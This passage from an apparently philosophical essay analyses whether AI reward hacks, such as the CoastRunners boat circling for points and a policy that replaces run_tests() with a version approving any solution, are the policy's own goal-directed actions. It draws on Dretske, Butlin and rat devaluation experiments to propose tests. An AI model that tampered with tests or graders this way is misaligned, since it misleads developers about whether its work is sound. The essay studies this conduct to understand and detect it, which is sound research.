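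An example in the appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows how much can depend on that boundary. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. If a model of the situation includes the blueprint, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision. If the model leaves it out, the algorithm labels the thermometer itself as a decision aimed at correct readings. Similarly, someone who compared scoring rules with finished policies and ignored the training in between would find that policies change to suit the rules, and might wrongly credit each frozen policy with the adaptation.

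Some frames can still be better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose between them by how well they predict or explain behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether a warning in the prompt will stop an exploit should look at how the frozen policy responds to the warning. To learn whether a better grader will keep the exploit out of the next model, the developer should look at what training does under that grader.

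Even a policy that behaves honestly after the notice may not be responding to its consequences, because earlier updates may have reinforced honest work whenever a prompt mentions graders. Kenton and colleagues' further check suggests a way to test this, which is to add to the prompt that nothing the policy does can affect the score. If the policy was pursuing the score, which solutions the grader accepts should no longer affect its behavior. If it had only learned to work honestly when graders are mentioned, it would probably behave honestly with or without the added statement. Psychologists use a related check on animals when they make a food less valuable and see whether the animal still works for it.

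### Later measures of the policy itself

Later researchers have mostly measured trained policies without including the training that produced them. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a 2024 measure from MacDermott and colleagues, starts with a possible goal, such as getting cheese. It predicts how something pursuing that goal would behave at each level of competence, with its choices otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these predictions fits the actual behaviour than random guessing does. A mouse that sees the cheese and always runs towards it scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

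A frozen policy can get the highest possible score on this measure, because the calculation doesn't test whether the policy would adapt. The measure also doesn't distinguish doing as well as possible from doing as badly as possible. If the developers of CoastRunners turned every point gained into a point lost, a boat that kept circling would count as just as goal-directed towards the new score as towards the old one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving negative scores to policies that do worse than chance. They also note that their measure covers only the conditions in which it was applied, and that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate a policy's true goals from goals that coincide with them.

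One of their experiments suggests that a policy and its training can appear to have different goals. The researchers computed the best policies for a small grid world with one to four goal squares. The policy's goal-directedness towards the environment's reward was 37.8 with one goal square but 16.8 with three, because many more policies would have done well with three. When the researchers instead measured goal-directedness towards whichever goal best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to be aiming for those in particular. Similarly, the circling boat may look more strongly directed at its three targets than at points, although training rewarded points.

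Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also score the policy itself. They check whether it is close to the best possible policy for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal, so a model does not count as less goal-directed because it lacks an ability. Most of the models it tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

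These measures don't contradict the case for crediting training, because they show how well a goal accounts for a policy's current behaviour, not what would change that behaviour. High scores are also weak evidence about which goal a policy has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned goals may still behave helpfully because doing so serves those goals.

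### Does training pursue the score or only select for it?

Kenton and colleagues describe agents as systems that choose an action because they "expect" it to lead to an outcome they want. But their formal test requires only that behaviour changes when its effects change, so training could pass it without expecting anything.

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between several options and receives a reward each time. Its second choice depends on its first choice and the reward that earned. The method identifies these choices as decisions aimed at reward, but only past rewards shaped the second choice. Training a policy works the same way, since a scoring rule can affect the weights only through episodes that have already happened. Being shaped by past rewards is not enough for means-end pursuit as defined here, which requires an expectation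 about the outcome.

Some training methods do make predictions. In *actor-critic* methods, a critic learns to predict how much reward an action will earn, and an actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in such a system, one aiming at accurate predictions and the other at high ratings. A less detailed model of the same system has a single agent aiming at reward. If pursuing a goal requires prediction, actor-critic training is more plausibly goal-directed than the method in *SimHack*, which only compares each score with the average of its group.

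Even without a critic, each update arguably involves a forecast, because the gradient in a policy gradient method estimates how the average score would change if each weight moved slightly. But this forecast covers only small changes to the current policy, and in practice it relies on the episodes in the latest batch. It contains nothing about an exploit that no episode has tried, whereas a planner could expect such an exploit to work before trying it.

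Stricter criteria would exclude most training algorithms. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, describes a test of intent that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophy. One dimension is foresight, meaning that a system predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions in later decisions. An algorithm that only reinforces what has already scored well would do badly on foresight.

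Some researchers also argue that anything able to adapt must contain a model of the world. In 2023, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues announced a result showing that adaptation requires a causal model, meaning a representation of what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, develops the idea. Its algorithm specifies various changes to the environment, obtains the best decision under each one, and infers the causal model from the points where the decision switches.

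The term "goal-directed" seems to fit a language model better than the training process. A policy that responded correctly to many different notices about its grader, including ones unlike anything in its training, would need some representation of how its actions lead to scores. Training doesn't have to work out the effects of a change from a description, because it runs episodes in the changed environment and receives the new scores.

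If adaptation alone shows that training pursues a goal, then natural selection probably pursues one too. The author who discussed spinal reflexes accepted this and called a reflex "an agentic decision by evolution". Readers who find that too strong can still accept the most useful part of the argument, that the exploit exists because of how the grader assigned scores and that a different scoring rule would have led to different behaviour.

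Training can respond to a new grader only after some episodes have received different scores, while a policy that expects an exploit to fail can drop it before it has failed. Researchers can observe this difference, so the choice between "pursues" and "selects for" is only partly about words.

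## The view that a history of learning makes the exploit the policy's own

By Kenton and colleagues' causal test, training is responsible for the boat's circling, because the frozen policy would keep circling even if circling stopped earning points. Philosophers who follow Fred Dretske look instead at how a system came to behave as it does. On their view, if the policy learned to circle because circling earned points, it can circle for a purpose even though it can no longer learn.

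### Dretske's account of action

Dretske wanted to separate action from mere behaviour, such as a knee jerk. He held that thinking and moving are not enough for action, because the thought has to control the movement. "The thinking must explain the doing", he wrote in 1999 (quoted in Bauer 2007, *Normativity without Artifice*).

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the account as three conditions. An output of a system is an action if:

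1. the system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its environment;
2. the system learns to produce that output when it is in those states;
3. it learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, and because the pellets taste good, a connection forms between that visual state and pecking. If red pebbles had triggered the state instead, pecking would have brought no food and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it "believes" there is one in front of it.

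Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause to explain how a belief can do this when nerves and muscles seem enough to produce the behavior. His *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are its *structuring causes*, since they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor. Similarly, the sight of a pellet triggers the bird's peck, and the fact that this visual state indicated pellets in the past helps explain why it now leads to pecking.

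The same analysis fits a policy that has learned to replace run_tests() with a version that approves any solution. The function's name in the prompt triggers the replacement. The structuring cause is the earlier episodes in which that name indicated a check the policy could replace, and replacing it earned reward. The policy need not have formed a plan in any of them. Critics of Dretske objected that such a history explains why one type of state leads to one type of behaviour, but not what the state's content contributes on a particular occasion. This gap is serious for reward hacks, because the history would explain why the policy tends to replace the function without showing that any belief about the grader made a difference in today's episode.

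Dretske did not count behaviour that evolution built in as action. The scarlet gilia is a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, which attracts pollinators. It must have some internal state that tracks the season and causes the change, but Dretske denied that the plant acts. His reason, in another passage that Bauer quotes, was that such plants "would change color whether or not their behavior succeeded in attracting pollinators".

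That reason seems to count against the frozen boat too, since it would circle whether or not circling earned points. A follower of Dretske can answer that success once shaped the boat's own policy, because updates strengthened circling when it earned points. Nothing similar happened to an individual plant, which inherited the result of pollinators affecting which earlier plants left offspring. The answer works only if the policy that circles now is the same one the early updates changed.

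### Dennett's objection

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, questioned why learning should have this special status. As Butlin reports the objection, evolution or a designer could set up the same link between environment, internal state and behaviour, so it is unclear why learning has to do it.

Imagine three boats that circle the lagoon in the same way. The first learned to do so in training, a programmer wrote the second one's steering by hand, and the third won a tournament among thousands of fixed programs. Dretske would say that only the first one acts, even though all three have an internal state that tracks the targets and turn in response to it.

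Butlin first replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents. He calls this reply unsatisfying, presumably because it repeats the judgement that Dennett wants justified. He then replies that agents need some autonomy, meaning independence from what their designers knew and from the information that shaped their initial form. Butlin says that a full defence would need more, and grants Dretske the point to discuss another problem.

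Reward hacks fit the autonomy reply fairly well. The designers of CoastRunners' training did not know that the lagoon earned more points than the race, so the policy's behaviour depends on information from its episodes. The hand-written boat would not be independent of its designers' knowledge in this way. The tournament winner is harder to exclude, because its designers may not have known about the lagoon either, and the information came from a contest it took part in but did not learn from.

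Dretske might have objected to applying his account to policies. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks.

### Butlin's instrumental view

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks Dretske's conditions count too many systems as agents. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it received an image and gave each category a probability. An algorithm then compared this output with the correct label and adjusted the weights to make that label more likely. After enough images, a certain pattern of activity in the network correlated with pictures of pandas, and it caused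 the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, but a heart does too without being an agent.

AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and one output has no effect on the next input. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and a new situation that depends partly on what the system just did. To do well, the system has to learn which outputs lead to situations where more reward is available. Butlin calls an output *instrumental* if the system produces it because it contributes in this way to good performance over an episode.

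On his *instrumental view*, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, at least some of its outputs depend on its inputs because of a process that includes learning. Second, this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs change later inputs must influence it, and it must function to promote a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over episodes of interaction. A robot that a programmer has given an efficient route through a maze is therefore not an agent, because it has not learned its instrumental moves. AlexNet is not one either, because its learned outputs are not instrumental.

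Q-learning is Butlin's main example of a method that meets both conditions. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves this estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later reward.

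A made-up version of the boat race shows what the formula does. The boat can hit a nearby target for 1 point, which ends the episode, or enter the lagoon for no points and then circle for 3. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves the estimate by half the error. On the first visit to the lagoon, the estimate for entering stays at zero, but the estimate for circling rises to 1.5. On the second visit, the error for entering is therefore 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and its estimate rises to 0.675. The estimate for circling rises to 2.25. On the third visit, the estimate for entering reaches 1.35. The nearby target can never be worth more than 1, so the boat now prefers to enter the lagoon, even though entering has never earned a point directly.

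Monte Carlo control reaches a similar result more simply. The system follows one policy through many episodes, records the total reward that came after each action in each situation, and averages the totals. It then shifts towards the actions with higher averages and repeats the process. An action's consequences affect these totals even though the system doesn't need to represent them, and Butlin thinks this is enough.

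| System | Agent on Butlin's view? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | It learns the right answer to each input separately |
| Q-learning | Yes | It passes credit for reward back to earlier actions |
| Monte Carlo control | Yes | Later reward counts towards earlier actions |
| R-Max, which learns a model and looks several steps ahead | Yes | It chooses actions for their later reward |
| A planner with a model from its programmer | No | It does not learn |
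| A bandit learner | No | Its choices do not change the situation it faces next |

Butlin excludes bandit learners because their best choice never depends on what it makes possible later. This exclusion is the hardest to accept, since bandit learners learn from reward, and Kenton and colleagues count their choices as decisions aimed at reward.

This exclusion could affect many reward hacks. Suppose a language model writes one program, receives one score, and the episode ends. If the whole program counts as one output, this is a bandit problem in which the prompt varies, and the policy is not an agent. If each word counts as an output, it becomes part of the input for the next word, and training can reinforce an early line because of what it led to. The policy then qualifies as an agent for much the same reason that Monte Carlo control does. Butlin's discussion of language models suggests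 counting each word, because he describes a model's outputs as joining its inputs when it writes a long text. How outputs are counted stops mattering if the policy runs code during training and reads the results, since its outputs then clearly change what it sees next.

Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents. Their predictions in training had no effect on what they read next, so they could not have learned to exploit such an effect. He mentions that developers further train some of these models by reinforcement learning, but does not say whether the resulting models are agents.

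### Why a frozen policy remains an agent

Butlin prefers to define agents by their actions. An output is an action if a learning process with the right sensitivity produced it, and an agent is whatever performs actions. A frozen policy is therefore still an agent, because the same learning history still explains its outputs. Butlin also sees some attraction in defining an agent as anything still able to learn in the right way. Under that definition, an untrained policy with random weights would be an agent until the developers froze it.

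On this view, a policy becomes an agent gradually as learning explains more of what it does, and the same should hold for a single exploit. When a policy first replaces run_tests() by chance, no earlier reward for doing so explains the replacement. After many updates have made the replacement common, the rewards it earned earlier largely explain it. Even if the code were identical in an early and a late episode, the policy would have acted for reward only in the late one.

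Butlin also points out that not every output of an agent is an action. So a developer could accept that a policy is an agent and still doubt that a particular exploit is its own doing. The exploit might be a side effect of something else that training reinforced, like the extra "iron" in Prime Intellect's stories.

Someone might prefer to define action by its immediate causes, such as reasoning just before the output. Butlin replies that neither AlexNet nor a game-playing network trained by Q-learning does much reasoning at that moment, so it would be hard to tell them apart by this definition. This reply is good only if the game-playing network is an agent, and a critic could say that neither network acts.

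### Functions and goals

The instrumental view is also meant to explain where a policy's standards of success come from. A heart can fail to pump, whereas nothing a glacier does counts as done well or badly. Many philosophers of biology hold that pumping is the heart's function because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. Butlin extends this account to learning by matching the parts of learning to those of natural selection. A learning system corresponds to a population, and its behavioural dispositions or network weights correspond to traits that become more or less common. The system's input corresponds to the conditions facing a new generation. Its outputs have effects, and feedback from the environment determines which of its features persist, much as the effects of traits determine how many offspring organisms have.

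In this mapping, an exploit is like a trait that has spread through a population, and the policy is the population. Butlin says the analogy is imperfect. *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not, which is a problem for anyone who thinks only selection can create functions. Butlin can avoid this problem by following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who treats learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. Some restriction on what counts as a function is necessary, since things can persist because of their effects without having a function. For example, a leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it.

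Functions belong to the parts of a system, while goals belong to the system as a whole. The activity pattern that AlexNet uses for pandas has the function of identifying pandas, but AlexNet has no goal. To have a goal, a system must learn by storing information about how inputs relate to later feedback and using it to make changes that tend to bring more reward. Its outputs can then be explained by their contribution to reward over an episode, in which only the whole system takes part. So a circuit that detects run_tests() has a function, while the policy has the goal of reward. The exploit succeeds by the standard that the policy's history of learning sets, although it fails by the designers' standard.

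An old doubt about biological functions also applies to trained policies. Bauer quotes the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that we talk as if survival were a goal in nature, although that idea comes from an onlooker. One could likewise say that updates preserve whatever scores well, and that the policy "succeeds" only according to the people who read the scores. Bauer defends natural standards of success but thinks the doubt is reasonable. Anyone who shares it can accept Butlin's whole account of how the exploit arose and still deny that the policy has a goal.

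### One exploit with two histories

Suppose two policies replace run_tests() with the same code in response to the same prompts. The first policy learned the exploit through updates that reinforced it because it earned reward. The second learned it by imitating thousands of the first policy's demonstrations, and never received any reward. Butlin argues that a supervised copy of an agent is not an agent, so on his view only the first policy acts for an end.

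The two training processes would have responded to different things. If the grader had started to reject replaced tests, reward would have stopped reinforcing the first policy's exploit, but imitation would have kept strengthening the second policy's exploit as long as it appeared in the demonstrations. One could object that the second policy also cheats because cheating works, since that is why the demonstrations contain it. Butlin answers that the instrumental value of cheating then explains only where the data came from and did not influence how the second policy learned.

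Learning from reward and learning by imitation are more alike than this example suggests. When scores are either 0 or 1, the simplest form of policy gradient changes the weights exactly as training the policy to imitate its own successful episodes would. The update rule therefore can't be what makes one policy an agent. Reinforcement learning is distinctive because it runs in a loop, in which the policy produces the episodes, the grader scores them, and the updated policy produces the next ones. Developers who repeatedly let a policy attempt tasks and train it to imitate its best attempts are running the same loop, so Butlin's view should probably count that policy as an agent too.

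Philosophers have long tested views of this kind with *swampman*, an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman would talk, plan and reach for food just as the original does, but he has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent. The AI equivalent would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of the first policy. This network would replace run_tests() every time, and it could work out what a new grader checks if the first policy could. Many people will find it hard to believe that such a network never acts for an end.

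The problem also arises in practice, because developers run many copies of one set of weights, and Butlin says his claims are about particular running systems, not algorithms. A copy presumably inherits the original's history, since otherwise hardly any deployed model would be an agent. But copying a file is no more sensitive to reward than imitation is. Butlin could reply that the file's history includes only the original learning, whereas the imitating policy went through a second process with a different standard of success. That reply is consistent, but it makes an exploit's status depend on whether someone copied the weights or the behaviour.

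### An exploit reinforced by luck

Butlin does not intend "goal" to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or the difference between *goal-directed* and *habitual* behaviour in animals. A rat that learned to press a lever for food may later press it out of habit, even when it no longer wants the food. The rat could still have a goal in Butlin's sense, because the lever press came from learning that was sensitive to reward.

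The first policy may be like that rat. Its history doesn't show that it expects anything from replacing run_tests(), or that it would stop if it learned that the replacement would fail, and means-end pursuit requires both. The two policies could also respond identically to a warning in the prompt, since their weights might be the same despite their different histories. Training records would therefore settle which policy acts for an end in Butlin's sense, but a developer would still have to test whether the warning works.

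An exploit that began by luck can thus be the policy's own action, with reward as its goal, even if the policy has never represented the exploit as a means to anything. In Prime Intellect's experiment, for instance, updates may have reinforced adventurous openings because "Tuesday" tended to follow them. If so, on Butlin's view the model wrote those openings for the sake of reward. Turner's claim about reward can still be true, because the goal Butlin describes comes from the policy's history, and the policy need not represent or prefer it.

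Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding kind of agency, in which systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The model that wrote about Tuesdays would qualify only if it had predicted the reward, and nothing in its prompt would have let it do so.

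## The view that only pursuit within the episode counts

On the strictest view of means and ends, an exploit is a policy's means to an end only if the policy carries it out, during the episode, because of what it expects the exploit to achieve. Prime Intellect's model had been rewarded for writing "Tuesday" but had no way of expecting a reward, so on this view writing it was not a means to an end. The clearest criteria for whether behavior depends on such an expectation come from experiments with rats.

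### Belief and desire in a rat

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call behaviour goal-directed if it rests on both a belief that an action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. They take this partly from Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*. The definition gives two criteria. A rat that presses a lever to get food should press less once it learns that pressing no longer produces the food, and also once it stops wanting the food.

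In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used these criteria to decide when an animal's behaviour should be explained by mental states. They restated their position in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), a reply to their critics Allen and Bekoff. They wanted experimental evidence that a belief and a desire had rationally combined to produce the behaviour. They were strict because people readily see intentions, even in sunflowers that turn towards the light, and they thought the practical challenge was to get rid of such explanations.

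They also specified that the rationality that counts is that "of the psychological processes of the individual agent, not of the evolutionary process". Evolution can fit an animal to its surroundings so well that its behaviour looks rational there whether or not the animal has any beliefs. To tell whether it does, researchers have to watch the animal where its acts no longer have their usual results. Similarly, in training, an exploit will look like a deliberate attempt to get reward under the grader that reinforced it, even if the policy has no expectation that the exploit will earn reward.

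### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson ran the classic experiment in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and gave them the other kind free. They then removed the lever and made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones, until the rats refused to eat that kind. When the lever came back, the rats that disliked their earned pellets pressed less than the rats that disliked the free ones.

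Every rat in this comparison had been ill and had come to avoid a food, so neither illness nor a poor appetite explains the difference. The rats must have known which pellet the lever produced.

The lever produced no pellets during this test, so any difference between the groups has to come from what the rats already knew. If it had produced pellets, even a rat that knew nothing about the outcome could have pressed less, because each press would have brought something unpleasant and weakened the habit. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals, and some of them then learned to avoid the sucrose pellets. In the unrewarded test, these rats pressed as much as the rats that still liked the pellets, but they pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. A researcher who ran only the rewarded test would have mistaken a habit for goal-directed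 action.

Devaluation experiments before 1981 all failed to find an effect. Perez and Dickinson explain that these experiments used *interval schedules*, in which food becomes available only after some time has passed, however often the rat presses. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio schedule*, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules while matching the chance of food per press. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule.

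Perez and Dickinson think the difference comes from what the rats experience. On a ratio schedule, faster pressing always brings more food. On an interval schedule, pressing beyond a certain speed brings no more, so the rat has less opportunity to learn that its pressing matters. People's beliefs followed a similar pattern in a 2001 study by Reed, where players of an investment game thought a key was more effective under a ratio schedule than under an interval schedule that paid equally well.

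This is a problem for classifying reward hacks by counting rewards, because two exploits could earn reward equally often in training and still differ in whether the policy's expectations control them.

### What more training does

In 1982 Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500 before making them dislike the food. In a later test without rewards, the rats with 100 presses pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but the rats with 500 pressed about as much. Extended training seemed to have turned an action into a habit.

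Other researchers have replicated this result several times, but not always. Perez and Dickinson mention rats that remained sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions of interval training, and two failed attempts to replicate a similar effect in people. Choice also seems to preserve this sensitivity, since rats trained on an interval schedule remained sensitive if they had two levers for two different foods, but not if they had only one lever. The amount of training is therefore poor evidence by itself.

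Perez and Dickinson propose that goal-directed control and habit add together. In their model, the probability of pressing is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(I·g + h − C)))

Here g is the strength of goal-directed control and h is the strength of the habit. I is 1 if the animal wants the outcome and 0 if the outcome has become worthless. The constants τ and C set how steeply the probability rises and where it reaches 50%.

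Some made-up numbers show why we can learn so little from behaviour before devaluation. Let τ be 10 and C be 0.5. A rat with g = 0.4 and h = 0.3 and a rat with g = 0.1 and h = 0.6 both press with probability 88%. When the food becomes worthless, the first rat's probability falls to 12%, while the second rat's falls only to 73%.

If policies work in a similar way, a warning that reduces cheating without ending it may show that the policy cheats partly because it expects a high score and partly out of habit. In the model, g also declines as pressing becomes steady, because the rat's recent experience no longer shows what happens when it presses less. Similarly, a policy that cheats in nearly every training episode gets little information about what honest work would earn.

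### Breaking the link between the act and the outcome

Devaluation tests the rat's desire for the food, while *contingency degradation* tests its belief that pressing produces food, by making pressing pointless and leaving the food as attractive as before. Suppose a pellet arrives with probability 5% in any second when the rat presses, and never otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that one also arrives with probability 5% in any second when the rat doesn't press. Pressing no longer raises the chance of food, so a rat that presses in order to get food should press less. A pure habit should change much less, because food still follows a press as often as before and continues to strengthen the habit.

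The rat has to learn about the free pellets by experience, so the result is harder to interpret than that of an unrewarded devaluation test. A rat that keeps pressing may be acting from habit, or it may still believe what its long training taught it.

An *omission schedule* goes further and gives the animal food only if it refrains from the act. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal, and so pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died out because the signal no longer preceded food. Once the pecking stopped, food followed the signal again and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

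Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal might rationally keep trying an act that seemed to work now and then. Some chicks in an omission experiment still got food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to maintain their belief that approaching the bowl worked. Heyes and Dickinson answered that this does not fit the pigeon's cycle of stopping and resuming. The pigeon resumed pecking because *not* pecking had brought food, but an animal that pecked in order to get food would have learned from this not to peck.

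Rat experiments also give a reason not to conclude too quickly that behaviour is not goal-directed. Thirst made rats work more for sugar solution only if they had already tried the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Rats without that experience would have failed a test based on thirst even though their behaviour was goal-directed, because making them thirsty would not have changed how much they wanted the solution.

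### Model-free and model-based control

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* system stores how good each action has proved in each situation, or just which actions to prefer. A *model-based* system learns what its actions lead to and searches through the likely consequences before choosing an action. The online post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a standard textbook that compares model-free learning to habit and model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour.

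The earlier made-up boat race, with 1 point for the nearby target and 3 for circling in the lagoon, shows why model-free learning fails the devaluation test. After enough visits, the boat's estimate for entering the lagoon settles at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Suppose the developers then make circling worthless and place the boat directly in the lagoon, where it learns that circling earns nothing. This is like making a rat ill away from the lever. The estimate for circling falls to zero, but the estimate for entering stays at 2.7 because the boat has not entered the lagoon from outside since the change.

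Back at the start, the model-free boat therefore heads for the lagoon. If it is still learning and moves each estimate by half the error, its estimate for entering falls to 1.35 after one visit and 0.675 after two. It chooses the target only after the second visit. If its weights are frozen, it enters the lagoon every time. A model-based boat predicts that entering leads to circling, which is now worthless, so it chooses the target on its first attempt.

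Only the model-based boat searches ahead in the way that Butlin links to acting for reasons in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. The same paper grants reinforcement learning systems a minimal form of agency, so Butlin can credit the model-free boat with a goal without claiming that it acts for reasons. Minimal agency is not enough under the view that only pursuit within the episode counts. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) uses the word "agent" more strictly still. It makes the ability to model what one's actions would lead to the essential property of agency, and by that definition the model-free boat is not an agent.

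One commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* objected that powerful model-free systems also seem goal-directed, citing OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play complex video games, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search removed. The commenter added that even a program that escapes mazes by following the right-hand wall seems somewhat goal-directed, though it is hard to find a model in it.

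Heyes and Dickinson's point about natural surroundings answers most of these cases well. The post describes two programs that make exactly the same moves in noughts and crosses, one by working out consequences and the other by looking up each position in a table. Nobody could tell them apart by watching ordinary games. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost, a program that worked out consequences could use the new rule at once, while the table would still contain the old moves.

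But the objection does expose a weakness in the comparison, because "model-free" describes how a system learned and may not describe what the trained network does. *SimHack* uses a model-free method, but the language model it trains may still predict what several possible scripts would do. Knowing that the training was model-free therefore isn't enough to tell whether a language model cheats out of habit.

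### A causal definition of intention

MacDermott and colleagues describe acting for reasons with the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the grass didn't need water, he probably wouldn't turn it on. In 2024 Ward and colleagues developed a formal definition of intention along these lines. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its behaviour if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative at least as good for the agent:

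value of the chosen behaviour ≤ value of the best alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

Suppose green grass is worth 10 to Mr Jones and the water costs him 2. Turning on the sprinkler is worth 8 and leaving it off is worth 0. If rain guaranteed green grass, leaving the sprinkler off would be worth 10, so by this definition he intends the green grass. If he had to pay the water bill anyway, leaving the sprinkler off would be worth −2, which is less than 8. He therefore doesn't intend the bill, although he knows he is causing it. The full definition also allows an agent to intend several outcomes together, but excludes any that are unnecessary to explain the choice.

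The same calculation applies to the policy that replaces run_tests(). Suppose it values passing at 1 and the extra work of replacing the tests at −0.1. Replacing the tests and passing is then worth 0.9, and submitting an unfinished program without replacing them is worth 0. If every submission were certain to pass, submitting the unfinished program alone would be worth 1, so the policy intends to pass.

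This calculation assumes that we know what the policy values, which is usually what we want to find out. Ward and colleagues also used their definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning systems and language models from behaviour. The obvious test is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the policy stops cheating, but this works only if the policy gains something by stopping. A rat saves effort by leaving the lever alone, but a policy that loses nothing by cheating might continue even though it originally cheated in order to pass.

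### Testing a reward hack like a lever press

In 2025 an AI safety researcher argued that reward hacks had changed. Narrow systems mostly found the earlier ones by accident during random exploration, and those hacks were either simple or slow to learn. Recent language models, on this account, often reason about how they will be evaluated and deliberately take several steps to get a high score, as when models told to win at chess tampered with the game's files.

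This seems to describe accurately what many recent hacks look like. But elaborate steps and talk about graders do not meet the animal psychologists' criteria, because earlier training updates could have reinforced both. The researcher's own explanations for the change include this possibility.

The tests on animals suggest how to check. Each version below is for the policy that replaces run_tests().

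| Test on animals | Version for the policy | Result if it cheats as a means to a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | The prompt says that replacing the tests still earns full marks, but that full marks are now worthless | It replaces the tests less often |
| Contingency degradation | The prompt says that every submission gets full marks, and that replacing the tests uses up limited time | It replaces the tests less often |
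| Omission schedule | The prompt says that only submissions with the original tests get full marks | It leaves the tests alone |
| Extended training | Researchers give the same notices to versions saved early and late in training | Both versions respond, unless a habit has taken over in the later one |

In some ways, policies are easier to test than rats. A prompt can announce a new arrangement, so the policy doesn't have to discover it through dozens of trials. A frozen policy also can't relearn through updates, but it can still learn within the episode. If it replaces the tests, sees an error message and then works honestly, it may only have abandoned a method that failed. The best evidence is what the policy does before it sees any result, which corresponds to the unrewarded test with rats.

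Experiments that change a policy's beliefs about its grader need a control like Adams and Dickinson's free pellets. Some episodes should include a notice of the same length and tone about a shortcut that the policy doesn't use, for example that the grader now rejects stored answers. If the policy replaces the tests less often after this notice too, and the drop is just as large, it is probably reacting to the mention of graders and cheating.

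Devaluation is the hardest test to transfer to a policy. Rats learned that a pellet was bad by becoming ill, and the thirsty rats show that even an animal with goals may need direct experience of an outcome's new value. Telling a policy in a prompt that full marks are worthless may therefore not change how much it wants them. Researchers also don't know in advance which outcome to devalue, since the policy may want full marks, a passed test or the user's approval. If it acts the same after one of these is devalued, it may still be pursuing another, just as a rat could keep working for sugar after it had come to dislike grain.

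### Whether a habit can be intentional

These tests would exclude much of what people do on purpose, such as changing gear while thinking about something else. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that model-free systems can have intentions too. The title refers to the psychological theory that divides thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, analytical System 2. A trained model-free system reacts to its situation without reflection, so Ashton and Franklin place it with System 1. They point out that philosophers of action already accept some habitual acts as intentional.

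One argument starts from the legal scholar R. A. Duff's definition of intention, by which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reinforcement learning system arguably wants what its reward function rewards. Training made its actions more likely because they tended to bring about that outcome, and this might take the place of the belief. By this argument, the CoastRunners policy intends to score points when it circles.

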